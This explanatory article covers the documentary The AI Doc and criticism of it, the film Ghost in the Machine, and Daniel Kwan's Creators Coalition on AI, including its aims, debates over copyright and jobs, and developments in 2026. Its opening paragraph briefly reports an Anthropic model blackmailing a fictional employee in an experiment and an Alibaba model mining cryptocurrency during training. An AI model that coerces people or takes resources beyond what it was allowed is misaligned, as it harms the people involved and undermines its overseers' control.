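Weiss-Blatt also disputed three claims. The first was an interviewee's statement that a model from Anthropic, which blackmailed a fictional employee in an experiment, had learned to do that on its own. Weiss-Blatt replied that the researchers had tried hundreds of prompts and put the model under heavy pressure. Both statements can be true, and viewers needed to hear the second. There is other evidence of this kind, however. Harris told Den of Geek about a model at the Chinese company Alibaba that started using its computing power to mine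 cryptocurrency during training, without any prompting.

The second claim is that selling a sandwich is more heavily regulated than developing AI. Weiss-Blatt listed many existing laws that apply to AI, from consumer protection to employment law. AI is therefore not lawless, but most of those laws deal with harm from a product and do not set rules for building a model safely. The third claim is that data centres could leave people without drinking water. Weiss-Blatt cited figures from Maricopa County, Arizona, where data centres used about 905 million gallons of water in a year and golf courses used 29 billion. The problem is therefore small across the county, though a single town could still run short.

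Her most serious point concerns Harris, whom the film presents as standing between the pessimists and the optimists, and whose view it gradually adopts. His Center had received $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, for policy work and messaging on existential risk. Harris and Raskin had also been the ones to approach the producers first, and they appear in the film and campaign with it. None of this makes them wrong, and Harris told the Associated Press that he has no financial stake in the film's success, but the audience should know that he is an advocate.

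The filmmakers answered the general complaint in interviews. Wang repeated Tremper's saying that the film is "a first date", meant to make people curious enough to come back rather than ask them to commit. Tremper said they deliberately showed Roher out of his depth and changing his mind, because most people come to the subject that way. Kwan explained that chief executives have no incentive to go on camera without controlling the message, so only an even-handed film could include them alongside their fiercest critics. Even then, he said, a few people he did not name "bristled" at sharing the film with the other side. The need for access explains why the film had to be even-handed, but not why Roher went so easy on the executives once he was interviewing them.

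### Ghost in the Machine

A different kind of documentary about AI premiered at the same Sundance a day earlier. Valerie Veatch began *Ghost in the Machine* after OpenAI invited her and other artists to test Sora, its video generator. Sora's racist and sexist output horrified her, as did OpenAI's lack of interest in it. She interviewed about three dozen experts and traced machine learning back to statisticians such as Karl Pearson, who developed their methods to advance eugenics, the movement to "improve" humanity through selective breeding. Sundance Institute's *"Ghost in the Machine" Is a Documentary* also describes footage of William Shockley, a founder of Silicon Valley, proposing to pay people to be sterilised.

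Bender gave interviews for both films and much preferred Veatch's, because it examines where the industry's ideas come from instead of just repeating them. Veatch rejects predictions of both doom and paradise and wants a culture of refusing technology, according to Computer Weekly's *Challenging AI hype narratives with director Valerie Veatch*. Kwan wants the largest possible coalition, including people who build AI. The films also differed in their resources. Veatch recorded interviews on her webcam and told Documentary magazine that films critical of technology struggle to find funding, while those that get it conclude that "the tech bros" should carry on. *The AI Doc* had a Hollywood distributor and access to three chief executives, but it fits her description only partly, because it encourages viewers to reject the path those executives' companies are on. The two teams discussed their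 approaches together in Sundance Institute's *Beyond the Hype*.

*The AI Doc* has little about filmmaking. TheWrap's critic found it strange that a film for an audience of filmmakers almost entirely left out the threat to their work, including companies' use of artists' work without permission. During production, Kwan had noticed that Silicon Valley was moving fast while the film industry seemed paralysed. He took up that problem outside the film, through the Creators Coalition on AI.

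## The Creators Coalition on AI and Kwan's case for it, 2025 to 2026

In July 2025 Kwan spoke in West Hollywood at an event of the Berggruen Institute's *Studio B*, a programme that brings storytellers and technologists together, and The Hollywood Reporter published an article about his "action plan". According to Clownfish TV's summary of the article, *Daniel Kwan Sounds the Alarm on AI*, he called for "unprecedented" collective action and urged studios, guilds and creators to stop working piecemeal. The summary also quotes him as "really terrified" of AI, but he had probably said that more than a year earlier, since the summary lists a March 2024 IndieWire headline with the same words.

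By then Kwan was already recruiting members. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, who runs the online creative community HitRecord, joined early. He said in HitRecord's *Announcing the Creators' Coalition on AI* that Kwan had "sparked" the group, which started work in the middle of the year. Its members spent more than six months talking to people from the major Hollywood unions, guilds, studios and agencies, according to downthetubes' *Creators Coalition on AI gathers steam*. They also got leaders of the directors', writers' and actors' guilds into one room with Producers United, the Teamsters and IATSE, the union of film crews. Kwan thought that Hollywood's private conversations about AI were too narrow and that algorithms polarised the discussion online.

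The group announced itself as the Creators Coalition on AI (CCAI) on December 16, 2025, a little earlier than planned, with 18 founders and more than 500 signatories. The founders included Wang, Gordon-Levitt, the actress Natasha Lyonne and the writers Lynn Renee Maxcy and David Goyer. The Decoder's *Oscar winners and Hollywood A-listers launch coalition to set AI rules* names Cate Blanchett, Guillermo del Toro and Paul McCartney among the supporters. A month later, Gordon-Levitt said many thousands of people had signed.

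PetaPixel's *Creators Coalition Will Face Down the Threat From Generative AI* (2026) lists the coalition's four aims:

- transparency, consent and pay when companies use people's content and data
- protection of jobs, and plans for workers who have to change theirs
- safeguards against misuse and deepfakes, which are realistic fakes of real people
- human authorship in creative work

The coalition does not oppose AI outright. In its statement, it describes the divide over AI as one between people who want to do it "fast" and those who want to do it "right", rather than between Hollywood and Silicon Valley.

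Kwan described a four-step plan in HitRecord's *The AI debate is fracturing the creator community*, a January 2026 conversation with Gordon-Levitt. First, the coalition would unite everyone who makes things, from studios and unions to YouTubers. It would then build new rules and systems, because existing laws and contracts predate the technology. Next, it would fight companies that ignored those rules, using lawsuits, state laws and public pressure. Finally, it would connect with other industries, so that teachers, truck drivers and doctors pushed back at the same time as filmmakers.

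Kwan hopes the states will regulate AI because he thinks the race between companies and between nations keeps the federal government from acting. Gordon-Levitt considers the international race mostly an excuse for businesses to make money. California is the obvious place to start, as the film and AI industries are both based there. The state already had some AI rules. In October 2025, TheWrap reported that Governor Gavin Newsom had signed SB 683, which the actors' union praised as action "against AI abuse". The same week, Gordon-Levitt called Newsom "too scared" to sign another AI bill. AI is an important industry in California too, so its companies can also influence state law.

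### The Uber analogy

Kwan uses Uber to illustrate the default path. When the service was new, he found it affordable and convenient. It took passengers away from taxis and got around taxi drivers' protections. Once it had captured enough of the market, nobody could compete, and it could dictate the rules. Fares went up and drivers earned little. Gordon-Levitt said he had recently paid more than $90 for a ride from the airport, and the driver said he was getting $30 of it.

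Kwan expects the same sequence in film: AI companies will offer an exciting new tool, work will move away from productions with guild contracts, and the companies will then set the terms for everyone. Supporters say the tools democratise filmmaking. Kwan replies that unless power and money are shared too, very few people will be able to support a family by making films.

The analogy works best for labour. Guild contracts protect people only while studios hire them, so AI could weaken the guilds without anyone breaking a contract, much as Uber hurt taxi drivers by taking their passengers.

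The Uber comparison works less well for prices. Uber needs many drivers and riders in the same city, which makes it hard for new companies to compete, but a filmmaker can switch from one AI tool to another fairly easily. After appearing on a panel with Kwan at Sundance, the AI researcher Andrew Ng wrote a letter, *Why Hollywood Worries About AI*, in which he names six video generators and says there are many others. Competition could keep their prices low for years. But it would not help the artists whose work the companies train on, because every company has the same reason not to pay them.

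Artists are in a weaker position than drivers in one respect. Uber needs a driver for every ride, while an AI company can train on an artist's past work and may never need that artist again. Gordon-Levitt points out that generative AI produces nothing without training data, but this gives artists power only if the law lets them withhold their work.

Unlike taxi companies, however, the studios have an incentive to keep some of their artists. The Ankler's *First Look*, an August 2026 article in a Hollywood newsletter, cites guidance from the U.S. Copyright Office that copyright does not extend to purely AI-generated material. A studio that replaced its artists with prompts could therefore not fully own the result.

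Gordon-Levitt had doubts about the analogy as well. He said that the taxi industry was exclusive and had corruption, and that it is debatable whether the world was better before Uber. But he thinks Uber exploits its drivers and that the law should make it pay them a living wage. This version of the argument is easier to defend because it does not assume that the old taxi industry or the old Hollywood was good.

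Kwan also mentioned Spotify, Airbnb and streaming. Streaming is the weakest example of outsiders imposing their terms, since by his own account the studios chased the technology companies and accidentally created the bubble themselves. It is a better argument for coordination.

None of this requires AI to make great films. Kwan compared AI video to McDonald's, which he loves, and which changed how the country eats without serving especially good food. He said AI video does not have to compete with *Oppenheimer* if it is free and good enough for most people.

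### Copyright and jobs

Kwan expects someone to settle the dispute over training data with or without the CCAI, because it affects the profits of chief executives. He told HitRecord he worries that everyone will then declare AI ethical, and that the "energy and leverage and power" behind the campaign will disappear before anyone has dealt with jobs.

A settlement could also leave out most of the people who made the films. Studios own most of the copyrights to Kwan's work. Actors at least own their likeness, but he asked what would happen to the cinematographers, costume designers and gaffers, who run the lighting. He had met the same problem with the video for "Turn Down for What", whose directors, including him, received none of its advertising revenue. Gordon-Levitt wants a law to deal with the old contracts, because nobody who signed them imagined their work could train a replacement.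 He would also like Google to trace each AI video to the YouTube videos it drew on and pay their creators a share, as YouTube already does with advertising. He admits this would not be easy.

Kwan's fear is reasonable, because the groups he wants to unite agree much more about copyright than about jobs. Studios, like artists, want to be paid for their work, but they can also save money by hiring fewer people. After a licensing deal, studios would have little reason to stay and help with the other issues.

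He therefore wants to pursue all four aims at once. With We Direct Music Videos, he had instead put off the issue of pay. He admits that the new agenda is "too much". It may also be slow, because the coalition needs very different people to agree on everything while companies keep training their models.

Kwan proposes an automation tax to fund transition and retraining for workers who lose out. He argued that companies that talk gleefully about replacing workers have a duty to look after them. Gordon-Levitt replied that businesses would not do this by themselves, and Kwan agreed that others would have to force them. Kwan did not give a rate or say exactly what the tax would apply to. A tax based on lost jobs would be difficult to apply, because someone would have to decide which ones AI had taken, and Kwan says the industry is shrinking and losing jobs to other countries even without AI.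 A tax on AI companies' revenue would be simpler, but would also fall on uses that replace nobody.

Retraining would not address all of Kwan's concerns. He also wants to protect existing jobs because they are where newcomers learn crafts that filmmakers have developed over a hundred years.

Ng agrees with some of this. He supports guardrails against deepfakes and help for people who lose their jobs, "perhaps via upskilling", but says most people in tech would prefer more permissive use of creative works. Kwan forecasts almost the reverse, that the companies will settle copyright and forget about jobs. Ng does not say who should pay for upskilling, however, so agreeing on it commits him to little.

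Guarding against deepfakes ought to be the easiest of the four aims. Kwan argues that every business should worry when nobody knows what is real, because a society like that cannot function. Protecting human creativity is much harder to turn into a rule. He compares imagination to a muscle and wants public programmes for creative health like those for fitness. He thinks 99 per cent of the ways people would use generative AI would be bad for society, and he does not want to use it himself.

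### Objections

In the January conversation, Kwan and Gordon-Levitt answered questions they had received since the launch, including whether the coalition was just a group of famous people protecting themselves. Gordon-Levitt said he was rooting for two young people with no money who could use AI to make the next blockbuster. Without rules, he argued, AI companies would take advantage of them too. He did not want the group to be "Hollywood preservationists", because he thought Hollywood was cliquish and had produced plenty of rubbish.

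Kwan added that 90 per cent of the guilds' members are ordinary working people, and that visual effects artists and voice actors take part in the coalition. He conceded that including them does not guarantee a good result. How the coalition makes decisions matters more than who takes part. Gordon-Levitt said the coalition was not "democratic exactly", although Kwan has refused to act as its chief executive.

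Others asked why Kwan did not demand a complete ban on generative AI. He said he shared their fears but the technology was already here. He argued that even if AI is a financial bubble and it bursts, the models will still work, just as the internet survived the dot-com crash. He thinks a ban would drive AI use underground, while a standard would let the industry reward people who use it well and penalise those who do not. He also said that anyone who asks for a ban gets laughed out of the rooms where people make the decisions. He wants to use his temporary influence to bring animators and voice actors into those rooms.

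Kwan's statement that "full-on bans never work on any technology" is too strong. Government bans on leaded petrol and on the gases that were destroying the ozone layer worked, partly because there were substitutes. That supports his other point, that people need a safe option. Individual productions can also refuse to use generative AI. The credits of A24's 2024 film *Heretic* state that it contains none, according to The Ankler. But a ban in Hollywood would not stop anyone on YouTube, where much of the competition will come from.

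Gordon-Levitt disagreed with Kwan about slowing down. Kwan said the divide was between people who want to move fast and break things and people who want to slow down and get it right. Gordon-Levitt said he usually bristled at that idea. "We should go fast," he said, as long as people steer towards good solutions and build them quickly. Kwan agreed that stopping completely was not viable, and said that disagreements like this one were the reason for having a coalition.

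They may disagree more than they seemed to. The coalition's own slogan contrasts "fast" with "right", so Gordon-Levitt was objecting to something he had helped to launch. A technology is also easier to steer when it develops slowly, because guilds and legislatures take years to reach agreement. But the coalition cannot make AI companies wait, so building alternatives quickly may be all it can do.

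Opposition also comes from people who want Hollywood to use more AI. *Hollywood Needs AI*, a guest column in TheWrap, argues that studios, writers and directors are losing vital time by focusing only on regulation, and should prove that they are the best in the world at AI filmmaking. Kwan's plan includes building, but he wants to establish trust and consent before discussing the benefits.

A more specific complaint was that some founders own, invest in or work for AI companies. Kwan took this to mean Lyonne and a colleague, whose company appears in the transcript as "Stereo", almost certainly a mishearing of Asteria, the studio Lyonne founded with the filmmaker Bryn Mooser. Kwan said the two started it because they worried about how larger companies were building AI. They trained its models entirely on licensed material, which he admitted makes the technology slower and perhaps worse. He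 wants people with technical knowledge to help write the standard, provided they share the coalition's values.

Even with good intentions, Asteria's founders have a conflict of interest, because Asteria will benefit if the coalition decides that ethical AI means licensed AI. They should at least stay out of that decision. Kwan's own argument about copyright also applies, since a licensed model meets the coalition's first aim but could replace just as many animators as an unlicensed one.

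The last objection was that the four aims leave out the environment. Kwan said he cared deeply about it, but that a volunteer group with little time or money should stick to what it knows and work with organisations that specialise in the subject. That division of labour makes sense, and he said the coalition might still take up the environment later. He welcomed local campaigns that had blocked data centres, and he thinks small models for specific tasks would need far fewer resources. He also said generative AI might sometimes do less damage than building film sets and then destroying them, but he had no figures for this.

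### Since the launch

In January 2026 everyone in the coalition was a volunteer, and it was looking for an executive director and funding. That winter it joined an alliance for AI education with the Sundance Institute, The Gotham and Film Independent, three organisations that support independent filmmakers. Michelle Satter's *Centering the Artist* describes a three-year programme that does not promote any particular product. According to Sundance Collab's *About the Alliance*, the programme offers free guides and events and a year-long fellowship.

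*Google Funds Sundance AI Training for Filmmakers*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that Google's philanthropic arm gave Sundance $2 million for AI education. The grant went to Sundance, not the coalition, but it is slightly awkward because Gordon-Levitt had used Google's video generator, Veo, as an example of AI trained on creators' work without payment.

Tremper, who produced *The AI Doc* with Kwan, presented the coalition's first quarterly update in June, in Sundance Collab's *Exploring AI with the Creators Coalition on AI (CCAI)* (2026). Tremper and Jim Geduldick presented another in September, and by then Kwan was busy with his next feature. It is unclear whether the coalition has found a director or funding, agreed on a standard for ethical AI, or taken a position on particular bills.

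The coalition does not bargain for anyone. The guilds negotiate with the studios, including over the contracts due in 2026, and it is unclear whether the CCAI influenced those talks. Kwan thinks such negotiations solve important problems but do not address the larger one of how technology companies release AI to the rest of the world. The unions are also building their own expertise. In October IATSE appointed Jillian Arnold as its first officer for labour and technology (Manfredi, 2026, *IATSE Names Jillian Arnold Union's First-Ever Labor & Technology Intelligence Officer*).

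In June, *Hollywood's AI war cools off* (Snow, 2026) described studios and creative workers as moving from resistance to cautious adoption. Kwan feared that a copyright deal would weaken the pressure for job protection, but that pressure may also fade as people get used to the tools.

Another group had been meeting privately since November 2023. The producer Kathleen Kennedy and Susan Ruskin, dean of the American Film Institute, brought together filmmakers, studio executives and technologists. The Ankler made the talks public on August 20, 2026. Mooser took part, but The Ankler could not reveal the full list of participants, and there is no evidence that Kwan was one of them. The talks were the kind of closed-door conversation he had complained about, although about 120 people attended the larger meeting that August.

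The group published a paper that divides AI use in finished footage into three kinds:

- Utility tools do technical jobs such as removing noise or cutting out a background. The rotoscoping tool that Halleck used on *Everything Everywhere All at Once* belongs here.
- In "Human Generative Workflows", artists control generative models closely and correct the results. The paper's example is *Dear Upstairs Neighbors*, a six-minute animated film by about 45 people, who trained small models on their own paintings.
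- Machine generation relies on prompts and replaces human creative work.

These distinctions could help the CCAI write a standard, since Kwan also wants a way to tell good uses of AI from bad ones. But even if artists keep control, a production may employ fewer of them than before. The paper leaves training data, licensing, consent and help for displaced workers to other discussions, and those are the issues Kwan most wants the industry to act on together.
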